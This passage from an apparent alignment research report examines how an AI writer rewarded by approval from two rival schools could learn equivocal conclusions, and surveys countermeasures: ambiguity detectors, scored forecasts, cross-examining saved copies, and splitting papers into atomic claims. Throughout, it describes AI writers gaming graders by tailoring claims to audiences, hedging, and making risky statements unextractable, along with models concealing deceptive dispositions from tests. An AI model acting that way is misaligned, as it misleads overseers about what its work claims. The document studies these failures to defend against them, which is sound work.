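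People did well on AmbiEnt once they saw the possible readings. When Liu and colleagues asked nine people to choose a single answer for each ambiguous pair, agreement was only 0.12 on a similar scale. Agreement rose to 0.67 when a version that spelled out one reading replaced the ambiguous sentence. People also accepted 97% of the correct readings as possible interpretations. These results support showing raters a rival restatement and asking whether the text allows it. But people also accepted 47% of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases made by translating a sentence into Yoruba and back, so some people will accept almost any reading offered to them.

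The models of 2023 did much worse. GPT-4, the best of them at this task, produced a correct set of readings for 32% of the ambiguous examples, compared with about 90% for the readings in the benchmark. It also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence could have either meaning, but also that it could *only* have the one and could *only* have the other. These numbers are out of date, and current models are far stronger.

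One of the errors could still mislead a developer. Models sometimes created two versions of a sentence by adding something to it, instead of explaining its ambiguity. Given "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added in one version that he therefore follows his dreams, and in the other that he therefore does not. An AI reviewer could make almost any research conclusion look ambiguous in this way. Requiring it to quote the words that support each reading would help, because the added words would not be in the paper.

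Liu and colleagues also tested a detector on 200 political claims that fact-checkers had examined. One model paraphrased each claim five times, and another judged whether the paraphrases followed from it. The detector flagged a claim if the second model gave more than one answer for any paraphrase. It caught 88.8% of the claims that the fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but these made up only 12.4% of the claims it flagged. Some of the other flagged claims were ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers had not mentioned. One, for example, was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long murderers must stay in prison before they can get parole, which could mean the shortest time or the longest. A developer could use a detector like this to choose conclusions for people to check, but it would be a poor basis for automatic penalties.

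### Answers that do not answer the question

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same language task. One of its 2026 tasks was to detect evasive answers in interviews with American presidents. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes the three main categories: clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes an ambivalent reply as one that allows several interpretations. In practice, the category also includes deflections, half-answers and generalities, so much of it is evasive or vague rather than ambiguous between two definite readings.

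*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a system that came eighth of 40 teams. It scored 0.76 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance over the three categories. Its main difficulty was telling ambivalent replies from clear ones, which human annotators also disagreed about. This distinction matters most for an equivocal conclusion, because a rater who sees only one reading thinks the reply is clear.

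The categories could still be useful to a developer because they separate claims of ignorance, which count as clear non-replies, from ambivalent replies. If the question is "Did training remove the disposition to deceive or hide it?", then "The test cannot tell removal from concealment" would be a clear non-reply, and the equivocal sentence would be an ambivalent reply. Seeing the question next to that sentence also makes it much easier to notice that it does not answer the question. A developer could show raters, or an AI judge, such a question with every conclusion, although someone who understands the dispute would have to write the questions.

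### When a detector settles on one reading

An AI judge that sees only one school's reading of "where its limits lie" will rate the sentence as clear. It will probably also find the sentence consistent with the data, because it checks only that reading against them.

Running the judge several times helps only if its readings vary. If it takes School A's reading 95% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten runs produces another reading is

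1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With a rate of 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. Using several models might not help much either if they learned from similar text and tend toward the same reading.

Models seem to settle on one reading in everyday situations. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash on 24 questions about social situations that the available facts could not resolve. In one, the person asking wanted to know whether they were overthinking a supervisor's unusual coldness in two meetings. Only 9 of the 72 responses kept the ambiguity open. The other 63 used cautious words such as "maybe" but favored a single interpretation, so a developer can't count hedges to find out whether an AI judge has considered more than one reading.

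The models also developed the narrator's interpretation more often when the narrator was personally involved (36% of responses) than when the narrator described other people (19%). An AI judge might similarly adopt School A's reading of a paper if a developer's prompt describes the paper in School A's terms.

This small study examined social advice, not scientific prose. One person coded the responses and counted any advice that presupposed one interpretation as a failure, which is a strict standard. Yuan and colleagues collected the responses in March 2025, so newer models may do better. The prompt told the models that they were helping someone interpret the situation, which may have encouraged them to choose an interpretation.

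A developer could instead ask a judge to find the strongest second reading and explain which words support it. This might work better than a neutral question, because models in the loophole experiments found ambiguities when finding them served a goal. For the same reason, an AI writer rewarded for ambiguity might find readings that a judge without such a reward overlooks. Direct AI ratings of ambiguity have already failed badly against DELTA on deliberately misleading policies. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) includes strategic vagueness among ten kinds of covert influence that automatic judges do not reliably detect in open settings.

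### Ambiguous wording and dishonesty

Even a perfect detector of ambiguous wording would not detect dishonesty, which depends on what the writer believed and was trying to do. A cautious phrase such as "may help in some cases" can be the most accurate description of weak evidence. In *Machine Bullshit*, weasel words were the most common kind of misleading language in answers on political topics, but a chatbot that declines to take a firm position on such topics is not necessarily deceiving anyone. The low agreement among annotators is another reason not to infer dishonesty from wording alone.

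Liang and colleagues also propose a measure that looks beyond the wording. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe. For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question, and y is 1 if the model tells the user that it is true and 0 if it says that it is false. If r is the correlation between p and y across many statements, the index is

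1 − |r|

An index near 0 means that the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because the claims would be the reverse of the beliefs, so the sign of r is needed to distinguish lying from sincerity. Training for user satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29.

The index requires a yes-or-no claim, which an equivocal sentence does not make. The sentence about the limits of training neither asserts nor denies that most of the disposition is gone, so y has no value. A developer could ask the model that wrote the sentence which reading it meant, but the model might make up an explanation afterwards.

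Choi and colleagues' intention check suggests a better test. In a separate session, the developer could ask the AI writer how members of each school would understand its sentence. If it cannot predict the two readings, the ambiguity was probably accidental. If it can, it had the knowledge needed to make the sentence ambiguous on purpose, but selection could still have produced the sentence without the writer using that knowledge. Reading the model's written reasoning might help, although Choi and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what a model does.

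Changing the audience would provide stronger evidence. The developer could give the writer the same data three times, saying first that the raters will come from School A, then from School B, then from both. If the writer makes a definite claim for each school alone and an ambiguous one only for both, it is adapting its findings to its readers. An accidentally ambiguous sentence only needs rewriting, but this adaptation would give the developer a reason to distrust the writer's other papers too.

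## Requiring predictions and definitions that can count against the text

An equivocal conclusion is hard to maintain once the writer has to predict what will happen next. In the running example, the sentence about "what behavioural training can do and where its limits lie" lets School A expect that more training would remove the remaining deception, and School B that it would not. If the developer demands an operationalized prediction, which is a forecast with a stated measurement, threshold, date and probability, the AI writer has to commit to a number. It must state the probability that, if someone repeats the training with ten times the data by the end of June 2027, the model will deceive in fewer than 2% of its answers on a test disguised as real use.

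Suppose School A puts this at 0.8 and School B at 0.15 (these numbers are also invented), so no single number suits both. If the writer states 0.7, a rater in School B can hardly keep reading the sentence as a report of concealment, and may withdraw approval before anyone runs the experiment.

Once the result is in, the developer can grade the forecast with the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(p − y)²

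where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A stated 0.7 earns a penalty of 0.09 if deception falls below 2% and 0.49 if it doesn't. A stated 0.5 earns 0.25 either way. The last two columns of the table give the average penalty that a member of each school would expect.

| Stated probability | Penalty if below 2% | Penalty if not | Expected by School A | Expected by School B |
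|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

Someone who believes that the true probability is q expects an average penalty of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The author controls only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q, so the author does best by stating the number they actually believe.

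A writer who wants approval from both schools can still hedge by stating 0.5. If the writer believes 0.8, this raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.09. If the hedge gained 0.2 in the bridging score, the developer would have to weight the penalty more than twice as heavily as approval to stop the hedge from raising the writer's overall score. But a numerical hedge is at least visible. Raters who see 0.5 know that the writer takes no side, as they do from the open version, and a writer who really has no idea ought to write 0.5.

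### Forecasts that both schools already share

The forecast concerns a disguised test because the two schools might predict the same result on the original one. School A would expect ten times the data to bring deception on the original test below 2% because training removes the disposition to deceive. School B might expect the same because a model with more training would hide that disposition better. If both schools and the paper give this result a probability of 0.9, the paper's forecast covers nothing the schools disagree about.

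The forecast therefore has to be a discriminating prediction, to which rival schools assign clearly different probabilities. Take a reader who thinks the two schools equally likely to be right. If deception on the disguised test falls below 2%, that reader's confidence in School A should rise to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.15) ≈ 84%

and if it doesn't, it should fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.85), or about 19%. On the original test the reader would stay at 50% whatever happened.

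Under a plain Brier penalty, an AI writer that chooses its own questions would learn to make forecasts that rival schools share, because these are usually the safest. A writer that believes and states a probability of 0.9 for a shared forecast expects a penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for a probability of 0.8 on a contested question.

One remedy is to score the paper's forecast against one halfway between the schools' forecasts, here 0.475. A paper that states 0.7 beats this benchmark by 0.19 if deception falls below 2%, and loses to it by 0.26 otherwise. On the shared question the benchmark is also 0.9, so a paper gains nothing by repeating it. An undecided author can state the benchmark figure and neither gain nor lose.

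The developer can also use the forecast question as one of the cases for measuring how differently the two schools interpret the paper. Before showing raters the paper's probability, the developer could ask them what probability they think the author would give, and compare the two schools' guesses.

### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists have tried fixing predictions in advance to test rival theories of consciousness, after each camp had long collected evidence for its own theory. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals design a test together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test of theories of consciousness, run by the Cogitate consortium.

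Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a neural network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that something becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this. Nobody can yet test the mathematical core of either theory directly, so the two camps agreed on predictions about brain regions. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), before the results came out.

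The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time. It scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Researchers who favored neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

| What the test examined | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
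|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | Best at the back, and the front adds nothing | The front too | Kind of image at both; orientation at the back, but barely at the front |
| Activity while an image stays in view | Lasts as long as the image, at the back | Brief bursts at the front when the image appears and disappears | Lasting activity at 25 of 657 electrodes at the back; the double burst at none of 655 at the front |
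| Which areas synchronise | Lasting synchrony within the back | Brief synchrony between the front and areas that respond to faces or objects | Neither, on the planned measure |

Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories. They declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Each camp then added its own interpretation. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of the workspace theory have published their reading of the data.

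Both camps could use the results to defend their theories. Supporters of integrated information theory could say that it had passed the agreed test on duration, and that only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas where the missing synchrony should have appeared. Supporters of the workspace theory could cite the information about images found at the front of the brain, and an unplanned analysis that found brief connections of the kind they had predicted. An outside commentary from 2023, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, judged that if integrated information theory had not won, its rival had certainly done worse.

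Because the predictions were fixed early, the workspace camp could not say afterwards that it had never expected a burst when the image disappeared. But fixing them did not settle how much a failed prediction should count against a theory. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists can revise their claims about brain regions and keep the mathematical core. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (2024) argues that all three predictions were new but fairly peripheral to the theories.

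School B could respond to a low figure on the disguised test in the same way, by saying that the model had recognized it as a test. A developer should therefore also ask each school beforehand what probability it would assign to removal if deception fell below 2%. If School B's answer barely differs from its present view, a low result would not bring the schools closer to agreement, even though their forecasts differ.

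The consortium had weighted its predictions by importance in advance but had no formula for combining the results, and Ferrante and colleagues call for one. A newer project will enter the competing theories' registered predictions into a formal Bayesian comparison. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, published in January 2026, describes the project's experiment, which tests whether differences in the brain's wiring distort perceived space even where neurons are silent, as integrated information theory predicts. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two Cogitate theories in monkeys and mice.

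### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

The trial closest to the alignment case was about the danger of AI. A 2022 forecasting tournament had revealed large disagreements between subject experts and generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI, all of them subject experts, and 11 sceptics, mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

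*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants worked together to find questions that would have answers by 2030, and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100.

Neither group moved much towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found could be expected to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between them by about one point. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, argues that ignorance of the other side's arguments cannot explain the disagreement, because two months of exposure to them would have changed more minds. Rosenberg's journal version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

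The two groups' estimates were much closer on another question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm of a broader kind within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. A paper that predicted "serious harm from AI" without a date or a definition could probably have won approval from both groups, because it would have left out the details that bring out their disagreement.

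The trial gives developers reason not to expect convergence. Requiring predictions makes it clear which side a paper supports, but the sides may remain as far apart as before. The dispute between Schools A and B about one training method may be easier to settle, since an experiment on that method could come within months. If their deeper disagreement is about machines smarter than humans, there may be no short-term test of it much better than the ones these 22 people found.

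### When the prediction itself is unclear

A forecast can be as ambiguous as the conclusion it is meant to clarify. When Rosenberg and colleagues posted a summary of their study on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that several of the operationalizations were confusing. The forecast "deception will fall below 2%" would be similarly confusing if nobody had said which answers count as deceptive.

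Prediction markets offer much better data on this problem. Their users trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and sometimes dispute whether it did. Early in 2026, for instance, traders had all seen Cardi B dance on stage at the Super Bowl but argued over whether it was a "performance". According to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), the market Polymarket ruled that it was, while its rival Kalshi more or less gave refunds.

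Hall and Paschal (2026), in *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, collected the rules of 10,000 contracts from these two markets. A language model scored each contract from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws, and a second model learned to predict disputes from the scores. Given a disputed and an undisputed contract, the second model picked the disputed one about three times out of four (an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance). The flaws that best predicted disputes were a vague central question, uncertainty about which person or thing counts, and the lack of a named source to settle the matter.

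Hall and Paschal caution that some famous disputes may have been in the grading model's training data, and that events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for. If so, clearer wording would prevent fewer disputes than the scores suggest.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, got a similar AUC of 0.78 on a much larger sample of 529,408 Polymarket contracts. Only 1,634 of these, or 0.31%, ended in dispute, so it is very hard to predict whether a particular contract will. Someone who reviewed the riskiest 5% of contracts would catch about 27% of the disputes, but 98 of every 100 contracts reviewed would not have been disputed. Automatically penalizing every risky-looking forecast would therefore be a mistake, but a developer could use such scores to decide which forecasts a person should read first.

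Mahrous and Di Pietro found that contracts with a clause for special cases, such as a postponed match, had almost four times higher odds of a dispute than contracts without one. Among contracts with such clauses, however, those that covered more special cases had fewer disputes. The researchers suggest that people add these clauses when they foresee trouble. A grader that learned only the first pattern would mark down authors for being careful.

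*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Language models given only a contract's rules and dates, plus twelve worked examples, barely beat chance at predicting disputes, and Claude was right 57% of the time. These models had far fewer past disputes to learn from than the other two studies used, which may explain part of the difference. But most disputes in the dataset seemed to come from outside events, such as conflicting news reports, and even perfect wording can't prevent cases that nobody thought of.

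Forecasts about AI have the added problem that many rival measures could be used to score them. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes an AI-related contract from its trading experiment because popular leaderboards and benchmarks can disagree on the same day, so the result would depend on which one the market's operator picked. In the running example, the forecast should name the disguised test, the person or model that grades the answers, and the rule for borderline answers. It should also specify what happens if nobody repeats the training by the deadline. Schools A and B should both approve these terms before they see the paper's probability, while neither knows which terms would help its side.

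### Questioning an earlier copy

Predictions test what a claim implies about the world. Another way to pin down a text is to ask its author to define its terms before the author knows which definitions would be convenient. Researchers at OpenAI developed a version of this in 2019 for AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue about a question too hard for the human judge to answer alone. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the trials, in which people played the debaters and argued about tricky physics problems. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one by any available means.

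The dishonest debaters often got away with false claims by shifting their definitions. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater says there are five, claiming that three are at most 5 and two more are "between 5 and 10".

If the opponent attacks the claim about two primes, the debater can say that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If the opponent objects that 5 now counts twice, the debater can say that "between" excludes 5. Each defence works on its own, and a judge with little time may not notice that they contradict each other.

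Cross-examination stops this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim, before it knew where the attack would come. Here the opponent asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim about two primes is false. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have shown that the two groups overlap and do not add up to five. The opponent can also ask several copies and show the judge any contradiction between their answers.

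Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes, such as a teammate who leaves the room and later answers from the earlier transcript. This is much easier with an AI system, because a developer can save its state and question it as often as necessary.

For the equivocal sentence, the developer would save the AI writer's state just after it had finished the paper, and ask ten separate copies whether "limits" means how far this round of training got or what such training cannot reach. If the writer has no settled meaning and each copy is equally likely to give either answer, the chance that all ten agree is

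2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

If each of ten copies has a 90% chance of giving the same answer, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35%, so ten copies are enough to expose most ambiguities.

The developer then adds the answer to the paper before raters vote. If the copies all choose removal, the sentence should score about as badly as the partisan version, which got 0.2. If they answer that the data cannot distinguish removal from concealment, the paper becomes the open version, which got 0.6. Either way, the paper loses the 0.8 it got from two incompatible readings.

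The questions should come in both schools' vocabulary, in case the writer adapts its answer to whichever school seems to be asking.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they give no success rate. They also prove that in an idealised form of debate, cross-examination extends the problems that honest play can settle from the class PSPACE to the class NEXP, which computer scientists believe is much larger. They expect any strategy for beating cross-examination to involve evasion, such as saying that a question is badly framed. In response, they propose that a debater who refuses to commit to a claim should not be able to use it later. They had no solution for arguments so large that neither debater could find the flaw.

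Barnes and colleagues tested debate on physics problems with one right answer, and told the judge that exactly one debater was being honest. But in a dispute between alignment schools, both sides may be honest and the right answer may be unknown. Cross-examination can still establish what a paper claims, but the claim may be wrong even if the answers are clear and consistent.

### Systems that nobody can test yet

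Many of the most important claims in alignment concern systems more capable than any that exist. A forecast about a small model's answers next June provides little direct evidence about those claims. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem when they consider training AI systems to predict the results of honesty tests, in the hope that the systems will get better at designing such tests. They object that this training is no better than the tests it uses. If the tests do not measure honesty, a system can predict their results perfectly and learn nothing about honesty.

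The same applies to a record of correct forecasts. A paper may be right about the disguised test but wrong about what the result means for a stronger model. Bowkis and colleagues also warn against counting related evidence as independent. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave. Ten accurate forecasts about versions of one test would deserve similar caution.

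This is a good reason to draw only limited conclusions from the forecasts. A developer could use them to check that a paper means something definite, and treat the larger claim about future systems as a separate statement, giving its uncertainty separately. The author would also have to say how much the test result should change a reader's confidence in the larger claim. School A might say it should change a good deal and School B hardly at all, which would at least show where they disagree.

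For some claims, there may be no test on which the two schools predict different results. If School B believes a capable deceiver would pass every test anyone can now build, both schools will predict a pass. The developer could waive the contested forecast in such cases if raters from both schools confirm that no available test would divide their predictions.

Waiting for results is a more practical difficulty. Training an AI writer takes many rounds of feedback, and a forecast that can't be checked until next year is no use for most of them. Experiments on small models are much quicker, as Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs show. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that people completed after the AI writer's training data ends. The developer would already know the results, but the writer would still have to predict them. Both options favor questions that are quick to answer,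 so the developer would have to keep some reward for slower ones.

### Conceptual work

A paper that proposes a better definition of deception may make no specific predictions. Rewarding successful forecasts could therefore add to the difficulty Cotton-Barratt sees in automating conceptual work. If papers could earn up to 1 point for approval and another 0.2 for beating the halfway forecast, an AI writer would gradually drop conceptual questions in favor of experiments, even if the field needed the concepts more.

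The simplest way to protect conceptual papers is to grade forecasts only in papers that report or interpret results, and to judge conceptual papers against each other. But an AI writer could then avoid the forecast requirement by presenting an empirical claim as a conceptual one. For example, "Training has limits that follow from the nature of deception" sounds philosophical but implies something about what more training would do. Someone has to decide which kind of claim it is, and members of the two schools may disagree about that too.

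Definitions can still make a conceptual paper specific enough to dispute. The developer could ask copies of the writer to apply a proposed definition of deception to difficult cases, such as a model that stays silent about a mistake nobody asked about, or one that gives an answer it believes to be false because its training rewarded that answer. If the copies disagree about whether these count as deception, the definition needs more work. Once they agree, raters in both schools can see from the answers what accepting the definition would mean.

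This requirement should not force a paper to settle every case. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' warning about choosing one meaning too early applies here, and a new concept may be useful before anyone has worked out exactly what it covers. "This definition does not cover silence" is an acceptable answer, as long as every copy gives it and the paper includes it.

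## Splitting a paper into single claims and scoring each across schools

Forecasts and cross-examination make a paper's meaning more definite, but raters still give the whole paper a single vote, which covers both the statements that both schools accept and the ones they dispute. A developer can separate these by splitting the paper into atomic claims, each a single assertion that a rater can judge by itself, and calculating a bridging score for each claim.

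### The procedure

1. An extractor, either a person or a language model, selects the sentences that assert something and leaves out headings, questions and background.
2. The extractor looks for sentences with more than one reading. If the rest of the paper settles which one the author meant, the extractor keeps that one. Otherwise it writes down each reading and marks them as rivals.
3. It rewrites every assertion as a short sentence that makes sense without the paper. This means replacing words such as "it" and restoring conditions such as "on this test".
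4. Raters from both schools read the paper and vote on each claim.
5. The developer takes the lower of the two schools' approval rates for each claim and combines these values into a score for the paper.

In the running example, the ambiguous sentence is "Training cut deceptive answers from 40% to 10%, showing what behavioural training can do and where its limits lie." It splits into three claims. The approval rates are again invented.

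| Claim | School A | School B | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on this test fell from 40% to 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Training removed the disposition to deceive (rival reading) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The disposition remains, hidden (rival reading) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The equivocal sentence scored 0.8 as a whole, but the lower values for its claims average 0.43. The open version splits into the same measurement and the claim that the test cannot distinguish removal from concealment. Each school gives that second claim 0.6, so the open version averages 0.75. The partisan version that reports removal averages 0.55, so splitting moves the equivocal sentence from first place to last.

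The separate values are more useful than their average because they show that the schools accept the measurement but disagree about its explanation. A developer who wants to settle the dispute therefore knows not to spend money repeating the measurement. A value of 0.2 shows that one school rejects a claim, but the claim may still be true.

### From biographies to research papers

The best-known method of this kind checks facts rather than opinions. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write short biographies. Human annotators broke each one into atomic facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is

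(facts that the source supports) / (all facts in the text)

ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. Scoring whole sentences would have hidden a good deal, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and they chose biographies partly because these contain few debatable statements. People can dispute whether an alignment paper's evidence supports its conclusion, so a developer would need votes from two schools in place of Wikipedia. Their decision to ask whether a particular source supports a fact, rather than whether the fact is true, carries over better. A developer could ask raters, "Do this paper's data support the claim?" A member of School A who believes in removal might admit that this test does not establish it. If enough members of both schools were that candid, both rival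 readings would get low marks from each school, and a developer could learn more about the evidence from the schools' approval.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a later method that pays special attention to ambiguity. It has three stages, each of which uses a language model. The first keeps only verifiable content. The second looks for ambiguity and checks whether readers, given the context, would probably agree on one interpretation. If they would not, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence, even if parts of it are clear. The third splits the remaining sentences into claims. One of the paper's examples of ambiguity is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". Without more context, a reader can't tell whether each company did both.

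A fact-checker can sensibly skip an unclear sentence, since a false verdict may do more harm than none. But skipping would backfire as part of a reward. In the running example, if the extractor kept the measurement and skipped the ambiguous remainder, the equivocal paper would score 0.90 on its one remaining claim and beat the open paper, which scores 0.75. An AI writer would learn to make its riskiest statements too unclear to extract. The developer could instead count a skipped statement as zero, which would lower the equivocal paper's average to 0.45, or send the statement back to the author for clarification.

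Claimify's first stage could cause the same problem earlier. Given a sentence saying that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles, "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization", it kept the claim about styles and dropped the rest as interpretation. The part of the equivocal sentence from "showing" onward has the same grammatical form, so Claimify might well delete it before checking for ambiguity, even though that interpretation is what the two schools disagree about. An extractor for research papers has to keep interpretations and label them.

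Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the source text. They did not measure how accurately it detects ambiguity, and they encourage others to develop ways to measure this.

### What splitting can lose

A claim can follow from its source and still mislead without its context. In another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith argues for government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations". A fact-checker might then find him opposing regulation of AI and call the claim false. To measure how often this kind of problem occurs, they compared each claim with a version that restored as much context as possible. For about 12% of Claimify's claims, the added context changed whether the evidence found by a search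 supported the claim. In the running example, "Deceptive answers fell from 40% to 10%" leaves out "on this test", which would matter a great deal to School B.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) classified the errors that splitting introduces. The extractor may omit details or the logical relations between statements, produce vague fragments, split simple facts into redundant pieces, or change the meaning. Methods that split very finely tend to produce redundant claims, and methods that keep only verifiable claims tend to lose context.

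These errors may be uncommon in straightforward text. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 hand-checked passages, five of them slight shifts in meaning. Correcting the splits changed the affected scores by only 0.07 on average. But veterinary answers presumably contain few sentences that rival experts would read in opposite ways, and a slight shift in meaning could decide the vote in a dispute between schools.

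People and models also split the same text into different claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT got different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner, Ebner and colleagues found that the same biographies get different FActScores depending on who or what splits them. In *DnDScore* (2025), Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze report that the method of restoring context also matters. A developer should therefore compare only papers split by the same extractor, and should not let the AI writer supply its own list of claims.

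Splitting also doesn't reliably make checking more accurate. Hu and colleagues had several models judge whether evidence supported claims from Wikipedia. A strong checker was right about 80% of the time on whole claims, but between 71% and 77% on split ones. (These figures give equal weight to supported and unsupported claims.) A weak checker improved slightly with two of the three splitting methods. *MiniCheck* (2024) also found no consistent gain. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims made results worse because some sub-questions drifted to side issues. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only if the checker has suitable evidence for each part and judges the parts reliably. ("Alignment" in that title means matching evidence with claims, not AI safety.)

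Alignment researchers probably resemble the strong checker more than the weak one, so the reason to split a paper for them is to find out which claims they are approving, not to make their judgments more accurate.

Two repairs look promising. Hu and colleagues asked a model to find and fix errors in its own split. On one set of ChatGPT answers, this raised the checker's accuracy from 58% to 67%, slightly above the 65% it reached without splitting. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) still splits the claim but scores the evidence for the parts against the full claim. A developer could do something similar by showing raters the original sentence next to each extracted claim, so that they notice a missing condition.

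### Extracting claims from scientific papers

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to papers, and the results depend heavily on what they extract. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had seven language models collect measurements from 18 articles using an expert's instructions. The best three averaged 92.6% accuracy, but on one of the hardest articles the average across models was about 76%. Some of the difficult articles reported one quantity by two methods, or gave a value in the text that the tables contradicted. Models also returned many extra results that a person would have to check. With that accuracy, a current model could probably extract "from 40% to 10%" correctly from most papers.

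Extracting what a paper concludes is harder to test. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), no gold-standard benchmark exists for drawing a complete set of atomic claims from a scientific text. Its own test used 50 paragraphs and 50 abstracts from datasets built for other purposes.

*RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in science, collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of papers. A panel of language models voted on which sentences stated a central finding. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the verdicts, but the models could all have made the same mistake. The study kept sentences whole, so the equivocal sentence would count as a single claim in such a collection.

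*Drift Inspector* (2026) does split sentences, drawing 16,576 claims about what papers contribute from titles and abstracts in language-processing research. Its instructions tell the model to write one proposition per claim, add nothing, and omit raw numbers and anything it is unsure of. The last rule has the same drawback as Claimify's when a score depends on the resulting claims. The quality check is worth copying. Annotators judged 180 claims without knowing that 44 were deliberate fakes, which added an unsupported detail, presented a motive as a result or generalized too far. A developer could plant claims that adopt one school's reading without saying so and see how many the reviewers catch.

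Automatic checkers still have trouble verifying experts' claims about papers. *Peerify* (2026) breaks peer reviews into atomic claims and checks them against the paper or its authors' reply. The best score on the human-verified claims was 0.37 out of 1. The small model that achieved it leaned towards answering "supported", the most common verdict in that set, so even this score may overstate its ability. The result is a reason to keep human raters for the voting step, although stronger models than those tested would surely do better.

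### When a single claim is still ambiguous

An extractor may choose one reading without noting the other. If it turns "where its limits lie" into the claim that training removed the disposition, School B rejects the claim and the paper scores 0.55, the same as the partisan version. If it extracts the claim that training concealed the disposition, School A rejects it and the score is the same. In both cases the ambiguous sentence no longer outscores the partisan one, but the author is held to a claim the paper may not have made, and the developer never learns that the sentence had two readings.

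The result is worse if the extractor copies the ambiguity. "Behavioural training has limits" is short, needs no context and follows from the original sentence, so it would pass most quality tests. But "limits" can still be read in the same two ways. If 80% of each school approve, the paper's average is 0.85, higher than the score for the unsplit sentence. A training process would therefore favor phrases whose ambiguity survives extraction.

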